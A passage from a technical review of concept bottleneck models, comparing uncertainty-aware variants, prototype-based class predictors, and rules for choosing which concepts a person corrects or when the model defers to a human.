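Representing concepts as clouds made little difference to accuracy. On CUB, the ProbCBM identified 68.0% of the birds and a standard model 67.0%. The ProbCBM still reached 67.9% when Kim and colleagues used the centre of each cloud instead of drawing points from it. On AwA2, where they kept only the 45 attributes that a photograph can show, its accuracy was 88.0% with or without drawing points, compared with 87.7% for the standard model. As in the first zebra example, taking the spread into account mostly changes the confidence of the prediction rather than the answer.

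The main benefit should therefore be a warning when a prediction is doubtful. Kim and colleagues first tested this on artificial pictures, each containing up to four handwritten digits, with the ten digits as concepts. When they covered the top half of a digit, the uncertainty of both that digit's concept and the class rose considerably.

The researchers covered a central 64-by-64-pixel square in bird photographs, about 5% of each picture. Uncertainty rose in a larger share of photographs with the ProbCBM than with a standard model, a CEM, or a standard model with Monte Carlo dropout, an older technique that runs the network many times with random parts switched off and compares the results. Larger patches and stronger colour changes produced more uncertainty. When the researchers sorted the test photographs into ten equal groups by uncertainty, the more uncertain groups had lower concept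 and class accuracy.

These results support the method, but the count on bird photographs is a weak measure. It counts a tiny rise in uncertainty the same as a large one. The patch in the centre also hides only some concepts, and a good uncertainty estimate should rise for a covered belly but stay the same for a visible beak. The digit test comes closer to checking this because the team covered one known concept at a time.

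Uncertainty can also come from the labels rather than from what the image shows. AwA2 labels concepts by class, so every deer is labelled as having horns and spots. For a deer that visibly had neither, the ProbCBM was highly uncertain about both. This is better than confidently predicting horns, but a person looking at the picture could see that both were absent.

### A less favourable comparison

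Penaloza and colleagues compared ProbCBMs with other models while testing CPO. They trained ProbCBMs both sequentially, as Kim and colleagues had, and jointly, to match the other models. These are the results without added label noise:

| Model | CUB task accuracy | CUB concept AUC | AwA2 task accuracy | AwA2 concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, joint | 75.3% | 0.937 | 90.0% | 0.959 |
| ProbCBM, sequential | 74.2% | 0.900 | 89.1% | 0.960 |
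| ProbCBM, joint | 76.6% | 0.943 | 86.0% | 0.945 |

On CelebA, the sequential ProbCBM was 30.2% accurate, compared with 28.3% for the standard model. Overall, the ProbCBM was roughly as accurate as the standard model but took about twice as long to train. Penaloza's version also had four times as many parameters, 90 million compared with 21 million. Kim's version had only 12.5 million, fewer than a CEM, so the two ProbCBMs were not identical.

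Randomly flipping the concept labels cut some of the ProbCBMs' scores by about half. Concept AUC on CUB, for example, fell from about 0.9 to about 0.45, so the model ranked photographs by concept about as well as guessing would.

This contradicts Kim and colleagues' expectation in the original paper that modelling uncertainty could make the model less dependent on correct concept labels. A likely reason is that randomly flipping a label doesn't change the photograph. The network can learn that hidden bellies are uncertain, because hidden bellies look alike. But it can't tell that someone changed the label on a particular clear photograph, so it can't widen the cloud for that photograph alone.

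ProbCBMs also did poorly in the tests with covered images. Penaloza and colleagues tested one on the bird with white underparts that they used to illustrate CPO. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ProbCBM's uncertainty was 0.68 for the original photograph and 0.76 for the closer view, although zooming in should make the concept clearer. Covering the bird hardly changed the ProbCBM's uncertainty, whereas the CPO model's reached the maximum of 1.00. The standard model did worst in one respect, because it had almost no uncertainty either before or after it went from certain that the underparts were white to 99% sure that they were not.

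Because one photograph is weak evidence, the team also covered random blocks in many CUB images and measured how uncertainty changed for concepts that the model had predicted correctly. Uncertainty rose more consistently in standard models, with or without CPO, than in ProbCBMs, where it seemed to go up and down at random. *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026), a paper on giving uncertain evidence to general-purpose models, still describes ProbCBM uncertainty as rising when relevant parts of an image are hidden, which matches Kim's tests but not Penaloza's.

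Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Kim and colleagues used mild random cropping, keeping at least 80% of each training image, so that the labels stayed mostly true. Stronger cropping would teach a model to predict "white underparts" even when they are out of view, rather than to become uncertain when something covers them. Penaloza's team tuned the learning rate and the weight of the concept loss but kept the original settings for the parts specific to ProbCBMs. Neither team isolated the cause, so anyone who wants to rely on a ProbCBM's uncertainty should first cover known features in their own images and check that the uncertainty rises for the right concepts.

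### Comparing the whole list with a pattern

A CLPC keeps ordinary concept scores and changes what happens next. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* introduced it as a replacement for logistic regression, the usual linear class predictor. It stores one pattern, or prototype, of zeros and ones for each class. For an image with scores ĉ, it computes the distance to the pattern pⱼ of every class j,

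d(ĉ, pⱼ) = |ĉ₁ − pⱼ₁| + |ĉ₂ − pⱼ₂| + … + |ĉₖ − pⱼₖ|,

and predicts the class with the smallest distance. This is the Manhattan distance, which simply adds up the differences. The paper gives an example with eight concepts:

| | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | c₄ | c₅ | c₆ | c₇ | c₈ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Scores | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | |
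| Difference | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

The total measures uncertainty, and the individual differences show how much each concept contributes to it. Here the seventh concept contributes most, with 0.5. If the scores are well calibrated, the total is also the expected number of concepts in which the image differs from the pattern. Averaging over yes and no gives the same distance, 1.4, as inserting the scores, so we don't have to choose between the two methods here.

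The program learns the patterns after it has trained and frozen the concept predictor. During training, each entry is a number between 0 and 1, which allows gradual adjustments. For an image of class j, the main loss is

d(ĉ, pⱼ) − (average distance from ĉ to the patterns of all other classes).

Minimising the loss pulls the correct pattern towards the image and pushes the others away. One penalty discourages patterns with many ones, and another, Σ p(1 − p), pushes every entry towards 0 or 1. At the end, the program rounds each entry.

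The pattern this loss learns for a class may differ from a typical member of that class. With classes of equal size and scores near 0 or 1, an entry tends towards 1 if the concept is more common in that class than in the others. A marking that appears on 30% of one species and 5% of the rest can therefore enter the pattern, even though most members of the species lack it. This matters little on CUB's voted labels, where a species either has a concept or doesn't, but it could matter for skin lesions, where images with the same diagnosis vary more.

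### When a CLPC declines to answer

The paper uses the distances for conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of plausible classes instead of a single one. The program measures how far each held-out image is from the pattern of its true class and finds the distance that 95% of the images stay within. For a new image, it returns every class whose pattern is within that distance. The set may contain one class or several. If it is empty, the model gives no answer. If the held-out and new images come from the same source, the set should contain the true class at least 95% of the time.

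The tests used CUB, a set of 2,000 skin-lesion images called Derm7pt with 7 concepts and 5 diagnoses, and RIVAL10, a set of 26,000 images with 18 concepts and 10 kinds of object:

| Dataset | Class predictor | Accuracy, single answer | Non-empty sets with the true class | Average set size | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Logistic regression | 76.5% | 92.1% | 1 | 29.5% |
| CUB | CLPC | 76.0% | 95.0% | 1 | 53.3% |
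| Derm7pt | Logistic regression | 66.3% | 87.3% | 2.15 | 0% |
| Derm7pt | CLPC | 64.8% | 94.4% | 3.38 | 0% |
| RIVAL10 | Logistic regression | 99.2% | 99.96% | 1 | 5.1% |
| RIVAL10 | CLPC | 99.0% | 99.9% | 1 | 5.4% |

When giving single answers, CLPC was almost as accurate as logistic regression. Counting empty sets as misses, CLPC's sets on CUB contained the right species for only about 44% of all photographs (0.467 × 0.950), compared with about 65% for logistic regression and the intended 95%. The paper notes that accuracy on CUB was much lower for test images than for training images, so the held-out images may have been too similar to the training images to set a realistic limit. On Derm7pt, CLPC's sets came close to 95%, but only by listing more than three of the five diagnoses on average.

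Distance is also only a rough guide to the kind of doubt. A total of 1.4 could come from one concept that clearly contradicts the pattern plus a few small differences, or from fourteen scores each off by 0.1. Distance also doesn't distinguish an ambiguous image from an undertrained concept predictor. Methods that attach an interval to each probability aim to make that distinction.

### Why equal weights can absorb errors

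CLPC, the whole-list class predictor, was more accurate than a linear predictor (logistic regression) on all three datasets when up to half of the concept scores moved to the wrong side of 0.5 at test time. Its advantage, averaged over 100 random repetitions, was greatest at moderate and high noise levels.

An example with five concepts shows how this can happen. Suppose that class A has the pattern 11100 and class B has 00011, so they differ in all five places. If the first two concepts are predicted wrongly for an image of class A, the result is 00100. This differs from A's pattern in two places and from B's in three, so A is still nearest, but a third error would make B nearest.

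In a weighted sum with weights 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, each concept adds its weight to the score if it agrees with A and subtracts it if it agrees with B. A positive score means A. If all five concepts correctly agree with A, the score is 9. An error in the first concept alone changes the score to −5 + 4 = −1, and the answer becomes B.

The general rule for patterns is that if the closest two differ in d places, the nearest pattern stays the same after up to

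⌊(d − 1)/2⌋

errors, where the brackets mean rounding down. Engineers use the same rule to design codes that survive transmission errors. Dietterich and Bakiri, in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, applied it to machine learning by giving each class a code word and training a model to predict its digits, which improved both decision trees and neural networks. They could choose code words that were far apart. With a concept bottleneck, the animals determine the patterns.

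Comparing whole lists is more like adding up weighted scores than the paper suggests. Every pattern entry is 0 or 1, so each difference is either ĉ or 1 − ĉ, and the distance is a weighted sum in which every weight is +1 or −1. A CLPC is therefore a linear class predictor that can't give one concept more influence than another, and the example above depends entirely on that restriction.

Whether the restriction helps depends on where the errors are. The weighted sum in the example fails after one error in the first concept, but it survives errors in all four of the others. If errors are independent, the two methods give these shares of wrong answers for the five concepts:

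| Error rate of the concepts | Equal weights | Weights 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for every concept | 0.9% | 10% |
| 1% for the first, 25% for the others | 5.3% | 1% |

The experiment corrupted every concept equally often, which favours equal weights. Real errors vary greatly between concepts, as Wu and colleagues found for faces, and a class predictor can do better by giving more weight to the reliable ones. Logistic regression could not learn such weights here, because the noise appeared only after training.

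The highest noise level was also milder than it sounds. A complete flip moves a score by 1, but a random value on the wrong side of 0.5 moves it by only about 0.75 on average. Wherever two patterns differ, an uncorrupted score therefore favours the right class by 1, while a corrupted one favours the wrong class by only about 0.5. Even with half the scores corrupted, the right pattern is still the nearest on average, which would not be true if half the scores were completely flipped.

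A predictor that reacts less to a wrong concept also reacts less to a correction. In the paper's tests, CLPC needed slightly more corrected concepts than logistic regression to reach the right class.

### Classes that differ in only one or two concepts

The formula gives a margin of zero when the patterns of two classes differ in only one or two places. With one difference, a single error there turns one pattern into the other, and with two, it leaves a tie. Even a hundred shared concepts wouldn't help to choose between the classes, because they add the same amount to both distances.

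This is a serious limit for classifying birds, because many species closely resemble others. A sparrow's pattern may differ from a gull's in twenty places but from another sparrow's in only two. The CLPC then protects the model from calling a sparrow a gull, which was already unlikely, but gives little protection against choosing the wrong sparrow species.

Chen and Zhao face the same limitation in a model that combines patterns with averaging. Their example is a no-entry sign with the attributes red, circle and slash. If someone tampers with the image so that red becomes blue, ordinary averaging gives a lot of weight to "blue, circle, slash", a combination that rarely appeared with this sign in the class predictor's training data. Their robust version assigns such a combination to the nearest known class if the combination has no more errors than the formula allows. But the formula bases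 the number of errors allowed for every class on the closest pair of classes, so two similar signs can reduce that number to zero for all signs.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, found a related contrast using an image generator that can switch features on and off. On bird images, a concept-based model changed its predicted species more often than an ordinary network, although the difference was statistically reliable only when they switched five of the 15 features. On RIVAL10, whose ten classes look very different, both models almost always kept their prediction. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness depends strongly on how similar the classes are and on which concepts the model uses. However, switching five features can make a bird look like another species, so some of the changed predictions may have been reasonable.

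### A more flexible class predictor

If a linear class predictor is too simple to handle doubtful concepts, a natural idea is to give it another layer. These are the CUB figures from the test in which Park and colleagues found that a second layer made results slightly worse:

| Noise rate | Linear | Two layers | Linear with SAM | Two layers with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 73.5% | 79.0% | 78.3% |
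| 20% | 50.3% | 47.4% | 54.2% | 51.6% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 3.6% | 5.0% | 4.1% |

The gap widens from 0.8 points to 2.9 at 20% noise. This is consistent with the extra layer fitting more of the noise, but the two-layer result varied by about 2 points between runs. Both predictors had failed at 40% noise, so we can conclude little from the smaller gap there.

A second layer can also improve accuracy very little on CUB. With clean labels, the linear predictor already identified 99.8% of the birds when it received every correct concept, so its mistakes came almost entirely from the concept scores. A second layer would be more useful where the class depends on a combination of concepts that no weighted sum can represent, such as having exactly one of two markings.

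Park and colleagues call the comparison preliminary. They tested only one alternative, and under independent training it learned only from recorded labels, not from uncertain scores. A two-layer network trained on the concept predictor's own outputs could learn which of that predictor's errors tend to occur together, but it could also exploit leakage more easily.

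## Asking a person to check the most uncertain concepts

Correcting concepts by hand takes time with any class predictor. The annotation times recorded in CUB average about 0.7 seconds per concept, or 78 seconds for all 112, so it matters which ones a person checks first.

### Rules for choosing a concept

Shin, Jo and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared rules that give each concept a score and send the highest-scoring ones to a person first. For concept i, let ĉᵢ be its predicted probability and ŷ the predicted class probabilities. Setting the concept to 0 or 1 would change the class probabilities to ŷ₀ or ŷ₁. The main rules are:

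- Random choice, the usual baseline, gives every concept a random score.
- Highest entropy uses H(ĉᵢ), which puts the probabilities closest to 0.5 first.
- Largest contribution to the class uses Σⱼ |ĉᵢ ∂fⱼ/∂ĉᵢ|, where fⱼ is the class predictor's output for class j. In a linear class predictor, the derivative is simply the concept's weight for that class.
- Largest expected change in the class uses (1 − ĉᵢ) D(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ D(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The score averages the effects of the two possible answers, weighted by their predicted probabilities.

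The expected-change rule needs two trial runs of the class predictor for every concept, or more than 220 for a CUB photograph. At 0.03 milliseconds each, these take about 7 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time the person spends checking concepts.

Halving the task error on CUB took 43 corrections when concepts were chosen at random and 12 when they were chosen by entropy. The rules differed less on SkinCon, a collection of skin-disease photographs with 22 concepts, where expected change worked best. Shin and colleagues also tested a rule that needs the true concepts and always corrects the largest error. It did very well on every dataset, so a better practical rule may still be possible.

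People more naturally name the colour of a bird's belly than answer a separate yes-or-no question about each possible colour, and naming it answers all of those questions at once. When CUB's 112 concepts were checked in 28 groups of this kind, choosing groups by entropy halved the error after 7 checks, compared with 11 for random choice. Sharing a fixed number of checks across a batch of photographs, so that difficult ones received more, also helped.

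### When the most uncertain concept is not worth checking

Entropy ignores how much a concept matters to the class. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model chooses between zebra and horse using two concepts, stripes and a tufted tail, and computes the score

s = 4 × stripes + 0.2 × tail − 2.1.

It gives stripes a probability of 0.8 and the tail 0.5, so the score is 1.2 and zebra gets 77%.

| | Stripes | Tufted tail |
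|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.72 | 1 |
| Contribution | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| Expected change | 0.22 | 0.0009 |
| Probability of zebra if the concept is present | 88% | 79% |
| Probability of zebra if the concept is absent | 12% | 75% |

Entropy selects the tail, although the prediction stays zebra whatever the person answers. The other two rules select the stripes. If the model is well calibrated, checking them has a 20% chance of changing the prediction to horse.

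The contribution rule has a different weakness. It multiplies the weight by the predicted probability, so it tends to skip features that the model has missed. If the model gives visible stripes a probability of only 0.02, their contribution falls to 0.08, below the tail's 0.1. Expected change still selects the stripes, with a score of 0.03 to the tail's 0.0006, because it multiplies the small chance of an error by a large effect.

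Entropy is also less useful when the concept predictor is very inaccurate. In tests on synthetic data, Shin and colleagues found that entropy did worse than other rules when the inputs were extremely noisy or when concepts varied a lot within a class. They suspect that in these cases the model's uncertainty is almost unrelated to its errors.

### What ten corrections recover

Park and colleagues applied these rules to models trained on randomly flipped concept labels. The table gives task accuracy on CUB with independent training. The last column is for models trained without SAM, the training method that favours flat minima.

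| Noise rate | No corrections | Ten at random | Ten by entropy | Ten by entropy, with SAM | Every concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 76.8% | 87.0% | 90.9% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 62.1% | 82.0% | 85.1% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 6.3% | 10.7% | 12.4% | 53.1% |

At 20% noise, ten corrections chosen by entropy raised accuracy by almost 32 points, compared with 12 for ten chosen at random. Entropy also did better than the contribution rule, possibly because the concepts most damaged by noise seem to be mainly features the bird has but the model misses, and the contribution rule gives those features low scores.

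The 12-point gain from random corrections is surprisingly large. At this noise level the model gets about nine of the 112 concepts wrong per photograph, so ten random checks would find only about one mistake. Part of the gain may come from concepts that were already on the right side of 0.5. Random flips push the scores towards 0.5, so changing a present concept's score from 0.8 to 1 can help even though the concept was not wrong. Checking by entropy benefits most from this effect, because it selects the scores furthest from 0 and 1.

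After five corrections chosen by entropy, the model trained with 20% noise reached 71.2%, close to the clean model's 74.3% without corrections. With corrections, the clean model reached 81.8% after five and 87.0% after ten, when the model trained with noise was still 5 points behind. SAM added 3.9 points before any corrections and 3.1 points after ten chosen by entropy. It therefore adds to the benefit of corrections but doesn't make them more effective.

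The simulated person in these tests supplies CUB's voted labels, so a correction can reveal a white belly that isn't visible in the picture. Each answer therefore gives the model information about the species that a real person might not have.

Shin and colleagues repeated the test on CUB with labels for individual photographs instead of voted ones. Neither random nor entropy-based corrections reduced the task error. Even correcting the concepts with the largest errors first helped less than with voted labels, and after about ten corrections the task error began to rise. The large gains in the table may therefore depend heavily on CUB's uniform labels.

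### Why corrections cannot repair the class predictor

The right-hand column of the table shows the highest accuracy achievable with complete, correct concept lists. It was still 98.4% at 10% noise and 89.4% at 30%, but fell steeply at 40%. The remaining errors come from the class predictor, because an intervention changes the concept values but not the predictor's weights.

Suppose that training on bad labels has produced the score

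s = 0.5 × stripes − 1 × mane + 0.2,

in which a mane wrongly counts against zebra. A real zebra has both features, so the fully corrected list gives s = −0.3 and a 43% probability of zebra. The prediction is horse, and no further correction can change it. Choosing concepts more cleverly doesn't help either, because every rule leads to the same list once the person has checked everything.

At 40% noise, correcting ten concepts chosen by entropy left accuracy more than 40 points below this limit. Many errors remained in the other 102 concepts, and the model's uncertainty probably did little to identify them. If the flips moved every score to exactly 0.6 or 0.4, all the concepts would have the same entropy, so it could not be used to rank them. Real predictions vary more, which would explain why choosing by entropy still did slightly better than choosing at random.

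On CUB, correcting the class predictor's training data would take less work than correcting concepts at test time. The dataset has 200 species, each with one list of 112 concepts, so a person would check 22,400 labels once. Making ten corrections on each of the 5,794 test photographs takes 57,940 checks, and new photographs would need more. A class predictor trained on the corrected lists should again identify nearly every bird from correct concepts, although the concept predictor would still make mistakes. This works only where all members of a class share the same concepts.

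*Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) tested models on inputs blended half and half with random noise, then supplied the true concept values. The models recovered their performance when the class predictor had the same mathematical form as the real relationship between the concepts and the answer.

### Does the proof show that entropy finds harmful concepts?

In addition to their experiments, Park and colleagues offer a proof that choosing by entropy approximately selects the "susceptible" concepts. In the main text, this means concepts whose accuracy falls more than average when the training labels are noisy. The proof uses a different definition, the expected reduction in the class loss ℓ from correcting concept i:

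δᵢ = E[ℓ(before the correction) − ℓ(after the correction)].

These definitions can give different results. Noise may make predictions of a concept much less accurate, but if the concept has zero weight, correcting it leaves the class loss unchanged. A concept that is always hard to predict may also be well worth correcting, even if noise doesn't make its predictions less accurate.

The argument has four main steps:

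1. For a linear class predictor with weights wᵢ, a first-order approximation gives δᵢ ≈ E[|wᵢ × (∂ℓ/∂f) × (ĉᵢ − cᵢ*)|], where cᵢ* is the true concept value and f is the class score.
2. The weights are assumed to be about the same size for all concepts, and the derivative ∂ℓ/∂f to be bounded. This leaves δᵢ proportional to the expected concept error, E[|ĉᵢ − cᵢ*|].
3. The expected error is 2ĉᵢ(1 − ĉᵢ), which the proof treats as roughly proportional to the entropy uᵢ.
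4. Susceptibility is therefore δᵢ = αuᵢ + εᵢ, where α is positive and εᵢ is random variation. As this variation shrinks to zero, ranking concepts by entropy gives the same order as ranking them by susceptibility.

The final step adds little because it assumes that susceptibility is a constant multiple of entropy, apart from some scatter. This scatter is what shrinks, not the noise in the concept labels, so the result doesn't mean that entropy works well whenever few labels are wrong.

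Equal weights are an unrealistic assumption. The concepts with the largest weights were nearly always susceptible ones, so weights and susceptibility are clearly related. Keeping the weights would change the rule to

|wᵢ| × 2ĉᵢ(1 − ĉᵢ).

In the two-concept example, this gives 1.28 for the stripes and 0.1 for the tail, so it selects the stripes, whereas entropy selects the tail. Also, a bounded derivative can vary between photographs, and a concept may be uncertain mostly in photographs where the class is already obvious.

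The error formula in step 3 is exact if the model is well calibrated. If ĉᵢ = 0.9, the concept is present 90% of the time, with an error of 0.1, and absent 10% of the time, with an error of 0.9. The average error is 0.18, or 2 × 0.9 × 0.1. For a single photograph, this formula and entropy rank the concepts in the same order, because both fall as the probability moves away from 0.5. But models trained on randomly flipped labels are not well calibrated for the true concepts. If flips alone have lowered the score of an obviously present concept to 0.8, the formula treats it as having a 20% chance of being absent.

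The absolute value in the first step is also a problem because it counts every correction as an improvement, even those that do harm. For example, two wrong concepts can cancel each other out, so fixing only one can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may not hold strictly and point to the measured correlation between entropy and susceptibility. On CUB, the correlation was positive among susceptible concepts and absent among the rest, while on AwA2 it was slightly negative among the rest. This is weaker support than it seems, because a user who doesn't know which concepts are susceptible can't limit the search to them. The gains in task accuracy are better evidence because they show that entropy was a useful rule on these datasets, though the proof doesn't establish that it will be useful on others.

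### Letting one correction update related concepts

In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, confirming that a bird is mainly yellow does not change the predicted colour of its crown. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) introduces the SCBM, which is designed so that correcting one concept also revises related ones.

The SCBM works with logits (raw scores) instead of probabilities. For each image it predicts a mean μᵢ for every concept's logit, together with a covariance matrix Σ. The entry Σᵢᵢ is the variance of concept i, and Σᵢⱼ measures how concepts i and j vary together. If a correction moves the logit of concept 1 from μ₁ to η₁, the new mean for concept 2 is

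μ₂ + (Σ₂₁ / Σ₁₁)(η₁ − μ₁).

Suppose that a yellow warbler is in poor light. The model gives "mainly yellow" a mean logit of −1 (a probability of 27%) and "yellow crown" −0.5 (38%). Both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8. A person confirms that the bird is mainly yellow, which moves that logit up by 2.58, to 1.58. The crown's logit rises by 0.8 × 2.58 = 2.06, to 1.56, and its probability becomes 83%. The person has answered one question, but two concepts have improved. (These probabilities come from the mean logits alone. The model itself averages over random draws.)

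The shift of 2.58 is the furthest the logit can move in the corrected direction within a 99% confidence region when the variance is 1. Koh and colleagues instead set the logit to its 95th percentile, which can move it the wrong way. If the logit was already above that percentile, confirming "mainly yellow" would lower it, and the model would also become less confident that the crown is yellow. The confidence region prevents this and also limits very large jumps.

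On CUB without added noise, the SCBM identified 69.9% of the birds before any corrections, compared with 67.7% for a standard model that also passes yes-or-no concepts to the class predictor. Its probabilities were also better calibrated, with an average error of 1.9% against the standard model's 2.4%. When the team corrected the most uncertain concepts first, the SCBM's accuracy rose faster than the other models', especially over the first few corrections. An autoregressive model, which also learns relationships between concepts, matched or beat the SCBM only when nearly every concept had been corrected, and it took about 15 times as long to make predictions.

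Some of these benefits don't require retraining the whole model. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a covariance matrix to a model that has already been trained. This made corrections more effective than in the original model, although the new model lagged behind a full SCBM for the first few corrections. A version trained with corrections overtook the SCBM in task accuracy after about 20 corrections. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also lets a correction update extra variables that have no assigned meaning.

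Random label noise should weaken these methods, because independent flips hide the relationships between concepts. If each label flips with probability γ, the covariance between two labels shrinks by a factor of

(1 − 2γ)².

At 20% noise, 36% of the original covariance remains, and at 40% only 4% remains. These figures don't apply exactly to the SCBM, because it models logits rather than labels, but it learns the relationships from the same labels. Park and colleagues did not report how well corrections spread in their noisy SCBMs.

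A wrong correction also affects the predictions for other concepts. If the person wrongly says that the warbler is not mainly yellow, the crown's logit drops to −2.56 and its probability to 7%. Vandenhirtz and colleagues leave the problem of uncertain or mistaken users to future work.

### When the person is wrong

Park and colleagues simulated mistaken experts by setting randomly selected concepts to the wrong value. Models trained on clean labels lost little accuracy from a few such mistakes, but models trained on noisy labels, which most need correction, lost much more.

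Shin and colleagues found that even one wrong concept prediction was associated with a 25% increase in task error on CUB. This seems to conflict with the finding that the clean models tolerate a few wrong interventions. The reason may be that a random intervention usually changes an unimportant concept, while a model's own mistakes tend to involve the features that separate similar species.

Some corrections are harmful because researchers commonly convert the "not visible" labels from CUB's workers to "absent". A black tern still has black wings when they are out of view. To isolate the effect of this conversion, Shin and colleagues intervened only on photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly. As they replaced more concepts, the task error rose to over seven times its original level. The person should therefore leave a concept unchanged when the feature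 is not visible.

*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that models whose predictions depended more on their concepts gained more when an intervention supplied correct concept values and lost more when it supplied wrong ones. Judging a model only by its gains from perfect corrections would therefore be misleading.

*Measuring What Matters* gives figures for this in a synthetic task that involves classifying robots. It compares perfect corrections with those of a fallible "expert":

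| Concepts corrected per robot | Accuracy, perfect corrections | Accuracy, "expert" corrections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| Up to 1 | 95.2% | 89.8% |
| Up to 3 | 96.6% | 89.0% |
| All | 97.3% | 90.6% |

The expert's first correction raised the score by about 6 points, but allowing more corrections made little difference. The benefit is also smaller than it looks, because always predicting the most common robot type appears to score 87.5%. A probabilistic model in the same benchmark got that score by predicting the same type for every robot.

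People also intervene for reasons other than fixing mistakes. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts used about half of their interventions to correct errors and the other half to adjust features. Lay participants with an accurate model mostly changed whether a concept was present, apparently to learn how the model worked. A developer who wanted to reuse recorded interventions as training labels would first have to separate the corrections from the rest.

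### Letting people state their doubt

Suppose a model gives stripes a probability of 0.8, and a person who is right 80% of the time reports that there are none. If the two make mistakes independently, their evidence is equally strong, and the combined probability of stripes is 50%. A standard intervention would set it to 0. But their mistakes may not be independent. Collins and colleagues point out that a concept that is hard for the model may also be hard for the person.

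One study first simulated people giving probabilities rather than definite answers, using chest x-rays and a task that involves adding handwritten digits. Models trained only on labels with no uncertainty benefited much less from uncertain corrections, even when the uncertainty was low. Training on labels with some uncertainty helped, but too much uncertainty made the models worse.

To use CUB's certainty ratings, a researcher has to turn words such as "probably" into numbers, and the choice of number sometimes changed task accuracy dramatically. The range of colours the doubt applied to also mattered. Suppose a researcher takes "probably red" to mean a 70% chance of red and gives nine other possible colours a 30% chance each. The expected number of colours is then 3.4, although the person probably had only one or two in mind. Spreading doubt this broadly made corrections considerably less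 useful.

Collins and colleagues built CUB-S to get better data. They asked 89 online participants to describe two bird photographs each for all 28 groups of concepts, which gave 4,984 answers. Participants selected the options they thought plausible and dragged a bar to show how likely each was. The models had repeatedly misclassified about half of the photographs, so the task was harder than ordinary CUB.

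Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, partly because they correctly gave many rare options a probability of zero, but a few were very poorly calibrated. On average, people gave unlikely options too little probability and likely ones too much, and their most common answers were 0 and 100. Some of the measured error may come from the reference answers, which were averages over each species, so a person who accurately described an unusual bird could appear to be wrong.

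When the team used these answers as corrections for concept embedding models, some changed a wrong species prediction to the right one and others changed a right prediction to a wrong one. This happened even with a selection rule that approximated the best possible choice of concept. Training on uncertain labels reduced the harm but did not remove it. The results support recording people's doubts, but also checking how well each person's stated probabilities match the facts before relying on them.

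### Deferring only when the person is more likely to be right

A model can also learn when a particular person's answer is likely to be better than its own. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, give each concept predictor a third option besides "present" and "absent", which is to defer to the person. The class predictor can defer too. For each decision, the ideal penalty is

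- 1 if the model answers and is wrong
- λ if it defers and the person is right
- 1 + λ if it defers and the person is wrong.

The number λ is the cost of asking. The expected penalty is lowest if the model defers whenever

(probability that the model is wrong) > λ + (probability that the person is wrong).

If λ is 0.1 and the person is wrong 10% of the time, the model should defer only when it has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. Under this rule, the model asks a beginner less often than it asks an ornithologist, whereas under an entropy rule it would ask both about the same concepts. However, the deferral rule requires examples of the person's answers during training.

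The ideal penalty is hard to minimise directly, so Pugnana and colleagues train with a smoother loss. They prove that minimising this loss leads to the same best solution if the predictors don't share parameters. In practice, they train a shared image network first, freeze it, and then fit the separate predictors on top.

Deferring to a person helped when the concept list was incomplete. In a test on CIFAR-10 images, the 16 concepts could not distinguish a cat from a deer. With no penalty for asking, a model that could defer on both concepts and classes reached 98.4% accuracy, compared with 90.7% when it could defer only on concepts and 91.9% when it could defer only on classes. With the penalty λ set to 0.5, asking was rarely worthwhile, and accuracy fell to 82.9%. The simulated person always knew the right concepts, so these figures are little evidence of how well deferral works when people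 make mistakes.

In the CUB test, the person could make mistakes about concepts, because Pugnana and colleagues generated those answers at random according to how certain the original workers were. They assumed that the person always knew the species. When the penalty for asking was small, task accuracy was close to 100% because the person named nearly all the birds. At λ = 0.1, the model classified about 75% of the birds itself. Once the penalty was no longer small, letting the model defer on concepts gave no significant advantage over deferring only on the species.

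That result is not surprising, because the test counts the voted labels as correct. Concept accuracy levelled off at about 95%, while the original workers agreed with the voted labels 82.5% of the time, so on average a person's answers could do little to improve the model's predictions of those labels. The same people might have helped more if the test had used labels made separately for each photograph.

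Deferral could still help with individual photographs. For a photograph of a sharp-tailed sparrow partly hidden by grass, the model deferred to a person on five of the 112 concepts, including features of the underparts and back. Some of the person's answers were wrong, but together they corrected the model's prediction of the species.

This method shares a weakness with entropy because its concept penalty does not depend on how much each concept matters to the class. In the earlier example, the model gives stripes a probability of 0.8 and a tufted tail 0.5. If these probabilities are well calibrated, the person is wrong 10% of the time and λ is 0.15, the model defers only when its chance of being wrong is above 25%. It therefore defers to the person on the tail, where its chance of being wrong is 50%, and not on the stripes, where the chance is 20%, although only the stripes can change the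 prediction.

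## Separating what the model has not learned from what is ambiguous

Entropy and deferral are both based on the probability that a concept prediction is wrong. A developer can't tell from that probability alone whether more training data would help or whether people interpret the input differently. CREDENCE, a concept bottleneck model for text, therefore measures these two sources of uncertainty separately for each concept.

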